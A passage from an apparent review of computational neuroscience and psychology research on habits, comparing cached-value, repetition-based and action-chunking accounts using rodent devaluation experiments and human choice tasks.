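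The stimulation did not seem to be rewarding, since mice did not come to prefer a place where they received it. It also produced no bias in a free-choice task, whereas stimulation of the ventral striatum did. The signal in the tail of the striatum apparently connects an action to a particular sound and does not make the action more attractive in general. Natural variation in dopamine was consistent with this. After a larger response in the tail, mice were more likely to repeat their choice and followed a more similar path to the port. These analyses used only four and six mice, so the stimulation results are stronger evidence. However, the mice in the stimulation experiment were still working for water. The experiment shows that dopamine in the tail can strengthen a response beyond what reward does, but not that mice would learn the task from repetition without reward.

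The researchers' simulations suggest that action prediction errors could not teach the task alone. The simulated value-free controller used these errors to update the strength of each response to each sound, with a rate of 0.01 in most simulations, the same as in the running example. On its own, it started by choosing left and right equally often and never improved. A controller trained by reward prediction errors learned the task by itself, and it learned faster when combined with the value-free controller. Repetition began to help only after the reward-trained controller had started to favour the correct side. These results illustrate both the objection about the first press and Miller and colleagues' reply to it.

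The mice followed a similar course. When Greenstreet and colleagues briefly inhibited neurons in the tail of the striatum, it did not affect choices early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. In trained mice, inactivating the tail impaired performance, while inactivating the dorsomedial striatum did not. The model reproduced this transfer of control without an arbitrator, because the researchers let the reward-trained controller's responses fade as rewards became predictable. This may answer Zhang and colleagues' doubt about arbitration, although it assumes a particular kind of forgetting.

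The simulation's treatment of negative action prediction errors changes what it takes to break a habit. Dopamine in the tail never dipped when a mouse made a movement, so the researchers set these errors to zero in their model of the signal. Applied literally to the running example, this rule would stop other actions from weakening pressing at all, and the other response would need 300 repetitions to catch up instead of 67. An old response would therefore remain available much longer if the brain only builds a competitor than if it also actively weakens the unused habit.

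Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as loud noises and air puffs, and have proposed that it carries a threat prediction error. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat signal and the teaching signal. They leave the connection with habits for future work. Their mice had learned a stable response to a sound, but they did not make the water worthless or reverse the contingency to see whether the mice would persist. The study gives good evidence for the kind of teaching signal the repetition account needs, but it does not yet show that this signal makes overtrained rats insensitive to devaluation.

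### Two meanings of "value-free"

The term "value-free" can mean that reward plays no part in learning a response, or that the agent consults no estimate of value when making it. A habit built by repetition is value-free in both senses. A response strengthened directly by reward, as in Thorndike's law of effect, is value-free only in the second. The reward has affected how strongly the situation triggers the response, but the agent stores no estimate of future reward.

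| What drives the press | Does reward affect learning? | Does the agent consult an estimate of reward when acting? | Effect of an unexpectedly unrewarded press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | Yes | Yes | Value falls |
| Response strengthened by reward | Yes | No | Response weakens |
| Response strengthened by repetition | No | No | Response grows stronger |

The labels in Greenstreet and colleagues' model illustrate the difficulty. Their value-based controller has a critic, which predicts reward, and an actor, which holds the strength of each response. Reward prediction errors train both, but the actor chooses from its own response strengths. The controller is value-based because of how it learned, but it could equally be called value-free if the term refers to how it chooses. The same is true of a network trained by policy gradients, which raise the probability of actions followed by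 better-than-expected reward, if the network chooses actions without estimating their value.

Devaluation tested in extinction cannot distinguish value-free responses that depend on reward from those that depend on repetition, because neither kind contains information about what the outcome is now worth. The two differ when the agent experiences a changed reward. On an omission schedule, where pressing loses the agent food, a response that depends on reward should weaken, provided that reward learning is still active, while one that depends on repetition should strengthen with every press. The distinction also matters for behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded actions and may never receive a reward of its own.

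Even a habit that is value-free in both senses usually has a history that involves value. Greenstreet and colleagues note that the mice first made the movements to get water, so the associations in the tail of the striatum indirectly reflect which actions were worth doing over the long run. They see this as an advantage, because short-term changes in reward don't disturb a stable response. In the corresponding brain region of primates, such associations can last for more than 100 days without reinforcement. An observer could therefore infer from the habit what the animal used to want, but not whether it still wants it.

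## Habits as chunked action sequences

In the two accounts so far, a habit is a single response that the animal makes because of something stored about that response. Dezfouli and Balleine propose instead that an animal that keeps performing the same actions in the same order eventually joins them into one unit, an action chunk. In their theory, the only decision-maker is a planner that works out where each option leads. With training, its options come to include chunks as well as single actions, and it does not evaluate the steps of a chunk while the chunk is running.

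In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) give the example of someone choosing between a restaurant on their side of the road and one on the other side. Choosing the far one starts a habit of walking to the crossing point, looking left and stepping out. After crossing, the person plans again when choosing from the menu. In Daw and colleagues' theory, the brain would have to decide before each step of the crossing whether the habit system or the planner should control it. Dezfouli and Balleine's theory needs no arbitrator between the two systems, because the planner chooses the habit.

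### Acting without looking

Under closed-loop control, an agent observes the result of each action and uses it to choose the next. In open-loop execution, each action determines the next, regardless of what the agent could observe in between. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) add in *Habits as action sequences* that the movements can still use feedback. For example, a monkey may guide its hand towards a button by sight even if it chose the button without looking.

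Much of the evidence that Dezfouli and Balleine review comes from a task in which each cue signals which button to press. After training, rodents, monkeys and people respond faster when the cues come in a repeating order than when the order is random. Speed alone is weak evidence of chunking, because an animal that expects a cue can prepare its response and still check the cue before pressing. But when the experimenters allow early responses, trained monkeys often press before the cue appears, so those presses cannot depend on it. After long practice, they do this on almost every trial.

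In another experiment, monkeys learned to press three buttons that lit up in a fixed order. The experimenters then changed which button lit up third. On the first trial after the change, and sometimes the second, the monkeys still pressed the old third button. They had evidently settled on the third press before seeing the light. The error soon disappeared, so the monkeys could still use the light to guide their presses.

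The rotated T-maze gives a similar result in rats. A rat starts at the base of the T and learns that food is in, say, the right-hand arm, with windows and doors around the maze as landmarks. The experimenters turn the maze 180 degrees, so that the rat has to turn left to reach the same place in the room. Moderately trained rats go to the place where the food was, while overtrained rats still turn right. The overtrained rats are ignoring the landmarks, but this does not show that the turn belongs to a chunk, because a single response triggered by the sight of the junction would produce the same turn.

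People seem to chunk too. In Dezfouli and Balleine's 2013 experiment, fifteen people each completed 270 trials of a two-step task. One key press brought up one of two slot machines, and a second press played it. The best key on one machine did not predict the best key on the other. Yet when a trial had paid out and a person repeated the first press, that person also tended to repeat the second, even if the other machine had come up (interaction p < 0.008). This tendency was absent when people changed their first press, so they were not simply assuming that a good key on one machine would be good on the other. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, second presses that completed a rewarded sequence took under 379 milliseconds, and those that broke it took over 437.

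### When a chunk pays

A chunk saves the time it takes to identify the new situation and choose again. In return, the agent sometimes takes an action that it would have rejected if it had looked. Dezfouli and Balleine turn this into a rule. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, arrives in state *s′*, and always takes *a′* next. If V(s′) is the value of the best action in *s′*, the expected loss from not looking is

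L(s, a, a′) = E[V(s′) − Q(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the states that *a* can lead to. (They write the same quantity with the opposite sign.) The chunk forms when

L(s, a, a′) < R̄τ

Here R̄ is the agent's average reward per second and τ is the number of seconds the chunk saves. Their product is the reward the agent would get in that time on average.

In the running example, the rat might join pressing the lever and entering the tray into one chunk. Suppose it earns a pellet every ten seconds, so R̄ is 0.1, and the chunk saves 0.5 seconds. The benefit is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. But the dispenser sometimes fails. If the tray has a pellet, entering is the best action and the loss is 0. If the tray is empty, suppose entering is worth 0.3 less than pressing again, so the loss is 0.3.

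| Presses that fail | Expected loss | Benefit | Does the chunk form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.05 | No |

The chunk breaks even when one press in six fails. A rat that earned pellets twice as fast would gain 0.10 from the chunk and should form it even if 20% of presses failed.

Calculating the loss afresh for every pair of actions would use up the time that chunks are meant to save. The agent can estimate it from reward prediction errors instead. In this model, the error after taking *a′* in *s′* is

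δ = r − dR̄ + V(s″) − V(s′)

where *d* is the time spent in *s′*, *s″* is the state that follows, and dR̄ is the reward the agent could have earned elsewhere in that time. The first three terms are a sample of Q(s′, a′), so on average δ measures how much worse *a′* was than the best action. It averages 0 when the rat enters a full tray and −0.3 when it enters an empty one. A running average of these errors, with the sign reversed, estimates the loss.

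When *a* can lead to several states, a plain average of the rat's errors can underestimate the loss. A rat that still looks before entering seldom enters an empty tray, so it seldom experiences the loss. If 10% of presses fail and the rat enters only a tenth of the empty trays it finds, the average gives a loss of about 0.003 when the true figure is 0.03. The model corrects for this by giving more weight to entries that the rat was unlikely to make in that state.

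Dezfouli and Balleine start the estimated loss at 2 and update it at a rate of 0.001, so that a chunk forms only after the agent knows the task well. With a true loss of 0.03, the estimate would take about 4,600 updates to fall below the benefit of 0.05. The chunk then forms and the updating stops, because the agent no longer evaluates the second action and so has no prediction error for it. The estimate therefore stays at about 0.05, above the true loss.

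From then on, only a change in average reward can undo the chunk. To prevent the chunk from repeatedly forming and dissolving, the simulations break it up only when the loss exceeds 1.6 times the benefit. With the loss fixed at 0.05, the average reward has to fall below 0.0625 per second for the chunk to break up. If the dispenser's failure rate rises from 10% to 30%, the rat loses 0.09 each time it doesn't look, but its average reward falls only to about 0.08, so the chunk survives.

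The model learns chunks from prediction errors, so dopamine should help form them. Dezfouli and colleagues cite evidence that, in capuchin monkeys, a drug that blocks dopamine disrupts the chunking of movements and one that mimics dopamine restores it. Running an existing chunk should not need the same dopamine signal. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (2019) reports that rats did not need one major dopamine pathway to carry out a press followed by an approach to the food tray.

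### How a planner comes to press for a worthless pellet

If a planner chooses the chunk by looking ahead, it should drop the chunk of pressing and then entering the tray once the rat no longer wants the pellet it leads to. Rats do behave this way with whole sequences. In an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues that Dezfouli and Balleine describe, rats learned to perform two actions in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats less often performed the sequence that had earned it, even in extinction. Chunking alone therefore does not make behaviour insensitive to devaluation.

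The chunk's start and end points matter. The lever task is a cycle in which the rat presses, enters the tray, eats and presses again. Practice can join entering the tray to the *next* press, as it does in the 2012 simulations, so that the pellet arrives in the middle of the chunk.

| Chunk | Where the pellet comes | Value to the planner just after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Press lever, then enter tray | At the end | Falls, because the planner looks at where the chunk leads |
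| Enter tray, then press lever | In the middle | Unchanged, because the planner does not look inside the chunk |

According to an appendix to the 2012 paper, the planner values such a chunk using the total reward and total time stored for the chunk as a whole, which the agent records each time it runs the chunk. In the running example, the stored reward is 1. When the rat learns away from the lever that pellets are worthless, the planner's value for a pellet falls, but the stored reward does not, since only running the chunk can change it. Pressing from an empty tray also keeps its value, because it leads to a pellet in the tray, and from there the rat can start a chunk that still appears to be worth 1.

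In the main text of the 2012 paper, Dezfouli and Balleine emphasise that the rat presses because it has just entered the tray. That explains the press, but not why a rat that no longer wants sucrose would enter the tray. Dezfouli and colleagues (2014) explain this by distinguishing two kinds of error. In a slip of action, the agent completes a chunk even though something has happened partway through that calls for a different step. In a planning mistake, it selects a chunk whose stored value is out of date. Both contribute to the habit, but persistence after devaluation depends on the planning mistake.

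The stored total resembles a cached value because it doesn't record which outcome produced it. However, it covers only what happens inside the chunk, and the planner still looks ahead to whatever comes after. The 2012 planner also searched only three steps ahead and used model-free estimates beyond that, which weakens the claim that habits can be explained without model-free learning. Dezfouli and colleagues accept that a model-free system may exist alongside the planner. The account also depends on the assumption that the planner never checks a chunk's contents, even though the pellet's current value is available to it. They justify this assumption by arguing that ignoring the contents makes planning with chunks fast.

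The model behaved as intended in simulation. After 3,000 choices, the agent had not formed a chunk, and it pressed less as soon as the outcome lost its value. After 9,000 choices, it had formed the enter-and-press chunk and kept pressing after the outcome lost its value, until the chunk broke up.

Under omission, pressing now delays the food. When the press is part of a chunk, however, the agent doesn't compute the prediction error that would correct a cached value. The planner could still learn that the chunk as a whole has become slow, but it doesn't switch to entering the tray without pressing because, in the 2012 model, the chunk replaces the single action of entering. That action becomes available again only when the chunk breaks up.

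How soon this happens depends on how much reward the rat loses. If each press in the running example adds ten seconds to the wait, the rat earns a pellet every 20 seconds and its average reward approaches 0.05, which is low enough to break the chunk. With a five-second delay, the average settles at about 0.067 and the habit should last indefinitely. Even with the longer delay, breaking the chunk would take almost 700 choices at the simulations' update rate of 0.002, ignoring the model's adjustment for differences in value between states. This could explain why Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice were still pressing more than the others after an hour of omission. For yoked animals, whose presses have no effect on the food, average reward never falls, so the model predicts that they will press forever. Dezfouli and Balleine note that this is hard to test because free food tends to suppress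 pressing anyway.

The explanation of omission therefore depends on the chunk replacing the single actions, which is a strong assumption. Dezfouli and Balleine concede that an animal probably doesn't always perform the parts of a chunk together. They suggest that the planner might occasionally interrupt a chunk, or that chunks might be added to the animal's options without replacing any. Their later analysis of people takes the second approach and keeps single actions available alongside chunks. In that version, devaluation would still have little effect because the chunk would keep its old value. But a rat that could enter the tray without pressing should be able to learn the omission schedule much as a moderately trained rat does. The two versions can't both be right about overtrained rats, and the 2012 simulation of omission uses only replacement.

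### When the chunk breaks up

In extinction the average reward falls for every rat, whether or not the experimenters have devalued the food. The model therefore predicts that overtrained rats will ignore devaluation at first and become sensitive to it later in the test, once their chunks have broken up. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this with 20 rats that had earned about 450 sucrose deliveries each. They used lithium chloride to make half of the rats averse to sucrose, then gave all of them ten minutes at the lever without reward. In the first five minutes the two groups pressed about equally often (p = 0.91). In the last five minutes the averse rats pressed less (p = 0.016), and the difference between the two halves of the test was also significant (F(1,18) = 5.80, p = 0.026).

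This result confirms a prediction made two years earlier, and it runs against the usual pattern, in which devaluation has most effect at the start of a test. However, the repetition account also predicts that a small effect of devaluation may appear partway through extinction, so the result does not support chunking alone. Dezfouli and colleagues themselves note that the absence of food may make the situation seem new or unstable, which could return control to a planner for other reasons.

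The chunking account also explains why rats trained on two levers stay goal-directed. If a rat sometimes presses the left lever after leaving the tray and sometimes the right, neither press reliably follows leaving the tray, so no chunk forms. Daw and colleagues' explanation depends on the possibility that the task will change, but on the chunking account the varied order is enough to keep the rat goal-directed even if the task never changes.

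### Can a single lever press be a chunk?

Most devaluation experiments record only presses on one lever, and the procedure doesn't require a sequence of actions. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that a press still never occurs alone. The rat turns to the lever, approaches it, presses it, goes to the tray, enters it, leaves and turns back. With practice, these movements can join into one unit.

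A series of presses may also function as one action. Rats that must press ten times for each reward often check the tray early in training, but later they check only after the last press. In extinction, the number of complete runs they make does not depend on how many presses each run contains, which suggests that they give up whole runs rather than individual presses. On interval schedules, animals press in bouts. Dezfouli and Balleine model each run or bout as a single press, but leave open whether it forms by the same rule as the larger chunk.

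The rule gives some reason to expect the chunk that the account requires. On a random-interval schedule, most presses earn nothing. That failure rate is far above the one in six that the running example allows, so a single press should not become chunked with entering the tray. Entering the tray and then pressing is a safer sequence to chunk, because pressing is the sensible next step whether or not the tray contained food.

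More direct evidence conflicts with this account of chunk boundaries. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* separates presses that rats followed with an approach to the tray from presses that they did not. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, devaluation reduced the press-and-approach combination less than it reduced isolated presses. Balleine and Dezfouli take this as support for chunking, and it does suggest that a press is less sensitive to devaluation when it is part of a sequence. But a press followed by an approach ends where the food would be, so the planner should have taken the outcome's lost value into account. Either the chunk continued beyond the tray, or the position of the outcome does not fully explain the result.

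### Skill and habit

*Hierarchical Action Control* lists four signs of a habit: the animal performs the action quickly, in nearly the same way each time, and as part of a chunk, and is insensitive to changes in the action's own consequences. The first three are also signs of skill, and people use skills deliberately, so a practised sequence could show those three without the fourth.

In *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), people with and without the disorder practised finger sequences on a smartphone every day for a month. The sequences became automatic in both groups. Both groups could then switch to a different sequence when it paid more money, but the patients tended to prefer the familiar sequence when the alternative was only shorter and easier.

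In the review exchange that accompanies *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a reviewer argued that the response to money counted against calling the sequences habits. The researchers replied that scientists do not agree on whether a habit must be independent of goals, and that the patients' choice of the harder sequence made the evidence mixed. They nevertheless adopted the reviewer's term "procedural habits" to distinguish these sequences from habits that devaluation does not change. *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (2025) takes the middle position that motor skills combine automatic processes with others that adapt to the situation.

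The chunking account predicts the switch for money. The payment comes at the end of a sequence, where the planner can consider it, so people should choose a better-paid sequence however automatic the old one has become. The account also predicts the behavior of the rats that performed two actions in different orders for different foods. Their response to devaluation shows that their choice of sequence was goal-directed, but not whether they evaluated each press within it. *Hierarchical Action Control* uses this result against the repetition account, since a sequence strengthened by repetition alone should have continued even after its food was devalued.

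Evidence from inside a sequence is harder to obtain. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022), rats learned to poke their noses into five holes, with some rats following a fixed order and others a flexible one. After devaluation, the flexible group poked less at every hole. The fixed-order group poked significantly less at the first and third holes but not at the second, fourth or fifth. A drop at only the first hole would fit the chunking account, but the drop at the third does not. The rats also stopped responding so quickly that they completed very few whole sequences, and the analysis had to use counts of individual pokes instead.

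Rats may also keep track of where they are in a practised sequence. In *Dorsomedial Striatal Activity Tracks Completion of Behavioral Sequences in Rats*, Vandaele, Ottenheimer and Janak (2021) recorded from a brain region that supports goal-directed action while rats made at least five presses in a row for a reward. Activity there changed gradually during the run, and they could tell from it how far the rat had got. This is compatible with a chunk, because a rat can track its progress without reconsidering each press. To test whether the rat can reconsider, an experimenter would have to change the outcome of one of the middle presses and see whether the rat alters that press or finishes the run.

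## Experiments that tell the three accounts apart

A cached value, a well-practised response and an action chunk could each explain why an overtrained rat keeps pressing during an extinction test for pellets it no longer wants. To tell which is responsible, an experimenter has to change something that affects one mechanism but not another, such as the size of the reward, the amount of practice, or what the rat sees partway through a sequence.

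### What each account predicts for the lever

Suppose the experimenter turns the dispenser back on after devaluation, so that pressing the lever produces pellets again, though the rat no longer wants them. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* points out that a model-free system can adapt only by experiencing the consequences of its policy directly, and here the rat gets that experience. Its cached values should fall, beginning with the step closest to the pellet, so the rat should lose interest in the tray before it loses interest in the lever.

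Habit strength, by contrast, doesn't depend on the pellets, and every press adds to it, so only the goal-directed controller can stop the rat. If the rat is running a chunk, each run updates the reward stored for the whole chunk. Once that reward has fallen far enough, the planner stops choosing the chunk, and pressing and tray entries decline together.

Varying reward size and practice one at a time separates cached values from repetition more cleanly. Suppose a rat trains on two levers in separate sessions and presses each one 300 times, but one gives two pellets and the other gives one. The cached values settle at 2 and 1, while both habit strengths reach 0.95. Now suppose both levers give one pellet, but the rat presses one 300 times and the other only 100. The cached values are both 1.00 to two decimal places, while the habit strengths are 0.95 and 0.63.

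Under the chunking rule, doubling every pellet doubles both the expected loss from not looking and the value of the time saved, so the same chunks form. The planner will still choose the chunk that has earned more. Extra practice makes it more likely that a chunk has formed, but doesn't make the planner more likely to choose it over an equally rewarding one.

A rat that plans would also choose the lever with the larger reward. Comparing reward sizes therefore works only if the experimenter rules out planning as the cause of the choice, for example by devaluing the pellets and then testing in extinction. A planner would then have no reason to prefer either lever, but the cached values would still be 2 and 1.

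New information can also separate the chunking account from the other two, depending on when it arrives. Suppose the rat has learned, away from the lever, that a light means the dispenser is empty. If the light comes on before the rat starts, a rat that plans in chunks can choose something other than pressing and then entering the tray. The rat has never pressed with the light on, so neither cached values nor habit strengths would lead it to stop. Now suppose the rat presses and then sees that the tray is still empty, as sometimes happened in training. The values and responses it learned for that situation both favour pressing again, but a rat in the middle of a chunk enters the empty tray anyway.

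| What the experimenter changes | Cached value | Value-free repetition | Action chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses deliver the unwanted pellet | Tray entry declines first, then pressing | Habit grows until the goal-directed controller overrides it | Pressing and tray entry decline together |
| Pressing cancels or delays the food | Preference reverses after a few experiences | Habit grows until the goal-directed controller overrides it | Pressing continues until average reward is low enough to break the chunk |
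| Larger reward, equal practice | Stronger preference | No difference | Planner prefers the better-paid chunk |
| More practice, equal reward | No difference once values have settled | Stronger preference | Chunk is more likely to exist, but planner has no preference |
| News before the first action | No effect at first | No effect at first | Planner can choose something else |
| Familiar news between two actions | Next action changes | Next action changes | Next action goes ahead |

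These predictions cover the habit alone. In a real animal, a goal-directed controller also influences behavior and can hide any of the predicted effects. The human studies closest to these comparisons did not devalue an outcome, so they test the mechanisms but not the overtrained lever press.

### Planned sequences and unplanned choices

In the two-step task, chunks can produce the same tendency to repeat rewarded first choices as cached values do. Someone who has chosen "left, then left" as a unit ignores the coloured screen between the two choices. When they see a picture of money at the end, they credit the whole sequence.

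Morris and Cushman noticed that this explanation works only because every win in the original task ends on the same screen. If the final screen shows which choice led to it, a planner can work out which first choice usually leads there, even after running a chunk. They therefore labelled the final screen with the choice that had led to it and replaced the win-or-nothing outcome with a score from −5 to 5 points. The score drifted separately for each of the four possible second choices.

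They first simulated 1,000 agents of each type. In the modified task, planners that used action sequences no longer showed a general tendency to repeat rewarded first choices (p = 0.57), while agents that partly relied on cached values still did (p < 0.0001). Then 96 people played 125 rounds each. The more points participants had just earned, the more likely they were to repeat their first choice, whichever route they had taken (b = 0.16, z = 8.4; b is the size of the effect in the regression and z is b divided by its standard error). The participants also showed the interaction between reward and route that indicates planning (b = 0.29, z = 12.4).

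The same people also seemed to use chunks. As in Dezfouli and Balleine's experiment, those who repeated a rewarded first press also tended to repeat the second, and did so faster, even on a different screen (b = 0.11, z = 7.4 for the choices). The different screen gave them new information in the middle of a sequence, but on some rounds they carried on as if the screen had not changed.

The chunking account could still hold if a person on autopilot ignores the final screen too and notices only the points. Morris and Cushman tested this with another 197 people. In their version, each first choice led to a red screen 20% of the time, and both options on the red screen earned the same points. A good score there gives no information about which first choice is better, so an accurate planner should ignore it. Someone who credits the points to a whole sequence should repeat that sequence after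 a good score.

People repeated their first choice more often after a good score on the red screen (b = 0.20, z = 7.0), but they did not show the sign of repeating the whole sequence (b = 0.022, p = 0.27). They did show it after the usual screens, and the difference between the two conditions was clear (b = 0.44, z = 10.7). They apparently planned which sequences to run, as Dezfouli and Balleine had proposed, but let past reward influence single actions without planning.

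This is good evidence against the claim that chunks explain all apparently model-free behaviour, but weaker evidence for cached values. Morris and Cushman acknowledge that a planner with a wrong model of the task can imitate model-free learning. They removed 84 people who said they had not believed the rules about the red screen, but others may have thought that a choice that had just led there was likely to do so again. When Morris and Cushman fitted complete models to the choices, the results of the second experiment strongly favoured planned sequences combined with partly model-free single actions. The results of the first experiment were less clear, because a model without sequences fitted almost as well as the best one.

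The main analyses also examine only the effect of the previous round. A person who remembers that left has just given a good reward will repeat left, and so will a person whose stored value for left has risen over many rounds. Telling these two explanations apart requires a task that limits what people can remember.

### Repeating mistakes

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) used such a task and looked closely at people's errors. Participants learned which of three keys went with each picture in a set, such as a cat, a cow and an elephant, and saw after each press whether it was correct. Each set had two to six pictures. Working memory holds a few items for a short time. Two pictures are easy to hold there but six are hard, so a slower kind of learning should have more influence in the larger sets.

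Each picture had two wrong keys, so the cached-value and repetition accounts make opposite predictions about which one a person will press next. Suppose someone has pressed wrong key A twice for the cat and has never tried wrong key C. If both keys started with a value of 1/3, two errors at a learning rate of 0.1 reduce the value of A to 0.27 and leave C at 0.33, so the next error should be C. If repetition strengthens a response regardless of feedback, the strength of A has risen from 0 to 0.19 and C is still at 0, so the next error should be A again.

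Collins examined seven data sets with 594 participants in total, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six of them the feedback was always accurate. When people had only a few pictures to learn, they avoided errors they had already made. With six pictures, this avoidance seemed to vanish in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two data sets it reversed late in learning, so that people learning larger sets of pictures tended to repeat their mistakes. Random pressing could not explain this, because enough of it to hide the avoidance would have made people much less accurate than they were.

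Models that combined working memory with cached values failed to reproduce the errors, even when the cached values ignored negative feedback completely. Working memory still helps a little with six pictures, so these models predicted that people would continue to avoid old errors. Explaining the errors required a process that made people more likely to repeat them. The best model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and a key after every press, right or wrong, although errors could strengthen it less. This process tracks how often the person has chosen each key for each picture, much like habit strength.

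The remaining data set came from 34 people whose feedback was accurate only 92% or 77% of the time. Averaging reward over many trials would have been useful here, but the same combination fitted best.

The slow process can't learn a task by itself. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, it performed at chance however often the better option was rewarded. When working memory had half the influence on each choice, it steered the agent towards the better option, and the slow process learned to prefer that option by repeating it. Its preferences then looked much like those of an agent with cached values. Working memory has the role here that Miller and colleagues gave to the goal-directed controller. An experiment with only two options may also fail to tell the accounts apart, because only one wrong choice is possible.

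Collins found no evidence of incremental value learning but could not rule it out. A model with all three processes also reproduced the pattern of errors, though it fitted less well overall. Collins notes that in some tasks of this kind, a later test without feedback, when working memory can no longer help, gives results that fit ordinary reinforcement learning. Since participants saw each picture only 10 to 15 times, the slow process resembles an early habit more than an overtrained one.

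### How much people remember

If people remember recent outcomes well, a single stored number for each action may poorly describe how they learn from reward. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* with 862 people who repeatedly chose among four options. Each choice earned 1 to 100 points, and each option's average score drifted over 150 rounds.

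The researchers compared many versions of Q-learning. The best one correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit it, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent neural network, which can carry information forward from earlier rounds in whatever form it learns, predicted 68.3%. To find the source of the difference, the researchers kept the structure of the Q-learning model, which remembers only one value per option and the last action, but let small neural networks learn the update rules from human choices. Accuracy rose only to 60.8%, and the learned rule for values was close to the ordinary one. Changing the update rules was therefore not enough to close the gap while the model's memory stayed this limited.

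Letting the model use the values of the other options raised accuracy to 65.4%. When the researchers instead gave it separate memories of past rewards and past actions, its accuracy matched the unrestricted network's, at 68.3%. This model calculated a new value for the option it had just chosen from the latest reward, rather than adjusting the old value. Its memory of earlier rewards determined how strongly the latest one counted.

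A running average of rewards doesn't adequately explain people's choices, because they were more likely to stay with an option when its reward had risen than when it had fallen. Q-learning predicts the opposite. If an option gave 80 points and then 60, its running average is higher than if it gave 40 and then 60, so people should be more likely to stay with it after the fall. People also chose the same option for an average of 6.9 rounds in a row, compared with 4.5 for the model with learned update rules but no extra memory.

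*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about people choosing among four options. The researchers could simplify a program discovered by AI to a rule that replaces the chosen option's old value with the latest reward, although the program had seemed to adjust that value step by step.

These results count against incremental averaging, but not against values altogether. The successful model in Eckstein and colleagues' study still gave each option a value that depended on reward and influenced the next choice. It also had a separate part for past actions. Eckstein and colleagues compare this division with Thorndike's laws of effect and exercise, though both parts do more than his laws describe. They fitted one model to everyone, so some of its advantage may come from recognising differences between people rather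 than describing how each person learns.

The cached-value account of the lever press would be less plausible if rats replaced old values outright with each new outcome. A single unwanted pellet would then bring the value of entering the tray down to zero, and the rat would respond to omission almost immediately. But rewards in the human task kept changing, so old outcomes were a poor guide. An animal that has earned the same food in the same way for weeks may rely much more on old outcomes.

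### Why habits are hard to produce in people

Extensive training is the usual way to make rats insensitive to devaluation, but it has been unreliable in people, including Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' students.

People may form habits in these experiments but correct them before they respond. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which habits controlled people's responses when they had to act fast, and goal-directed control took over when they had more time. A test without a deadline could therefore miss these habits. Laboratory training may also be too short or too uniform to produce habits, since everyday habits such as making coffee come from hundreds of repetitions in varied circumstances.

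Another approach is to look for the effect of practice directly, without making any reward worthless. Nebe and colleagues had people choose between pairs of shapes worth different numbers of points. A circle and a pentagon were both worth five, but the pairs were arranged so that someone who always took the larger reward would choose the pentagon 30 times in a session and the circle 10 times. As in the lever comparison, the rewards were equal but the amount of practice differed, and people developed a stronger habit of making the more frequent choice.

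Repetition is a better explanation than people having learned the pentagon's value more fully. The amount of experience could matter, because at a learning rate of 0.1, ten experiences bring a value only 65% of the way to its final level, compared with 96% for thirty. But each round showed what both shapes were worth, including the one the person had not chosen, and the circle appeared 40 times in a session, so people had plenty of chances to learn its value.

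Experiments like this also have to control for how recently people made each response. In a colour-sorting task that Melnikoff and colleagues describe, recency predicted responses better than the number of past repetitions. They doubt that recency explains the results of standard habit experiments, because these usually vary practice while keeping recency constant.

### Habits against the clock

Wagner and colleagues combined long practice with a tight deadline. Sixty people, tested over two days, had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target's position on the screen. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which the participants were not told about. By the end, they had gone through the sequence 280 times. They responded about 10 milliseconds faster in the sequence blocks than in random ones and made slightly fewer errors.

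On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and participants could choose either. One earned a point 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions had the better odds. In the repeating blocks, one of the two targets was always the next position in the sequence. Habit and goal agreed on trials where that target had the better odds and conflicted on the rest.

People chose the key with the higher reward most often when the sequence also led to it, less often in random blocks, and least often when the sequence led to the other key. All three differences were significant. Even when the sequence led to the other key, they chose the key with the higher reward more than half the time. Practice therefore made people more likely to press the next key in the sequence, but they were not running the whole sequence as a chunk without looking, because then they would have pressed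 that key regardless of the reward.

The researchers' measure of habit, R(a), is the proportion of times that a person had followed the last two presses with key *a*. In the simplest repetition model, the probability of choosing the better-paid key is

p = σ(θ_Q ΔQ + θ_R ΔR)

Here ΔQ is the difference in learned value between the better-rewarded key and the other one, and ΔR is the difference in repetition. θ_Q and θ_R are the weights on these differences, and σ turns their weighted sum into a probability. Suppose ΔQ is 0.6, the weights are 3 and 0.5, and the person has followed the last two presses with one of the keys 90% of the time and with the other 4%. The model then chooses the better-rewarded key 90% of the time when it is the practised one and 80% when it is not. Without habit, the figure would be 86%.

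Models with this repetition term fitted better than models that used only learned values, with average scores of 43,330 and 44,306 respectively (lower is better). In the best model, people could also reduce the habit's influence when it conflicted with the more valuable choice. Across the whole group, this model's advantage over the simplest repetition model was within the margin of error. At the individual level, there was substantial evidence for the more flexible model in 30 of the 60 participants, and for the simplest one in 7. So about half the participants seem to have held the habit back when it conflicted with their goal. Stronger motivation to earn points is an unlikely explanation, because these people gave learned value no more weight than the others did, and on the second day they gave it less.

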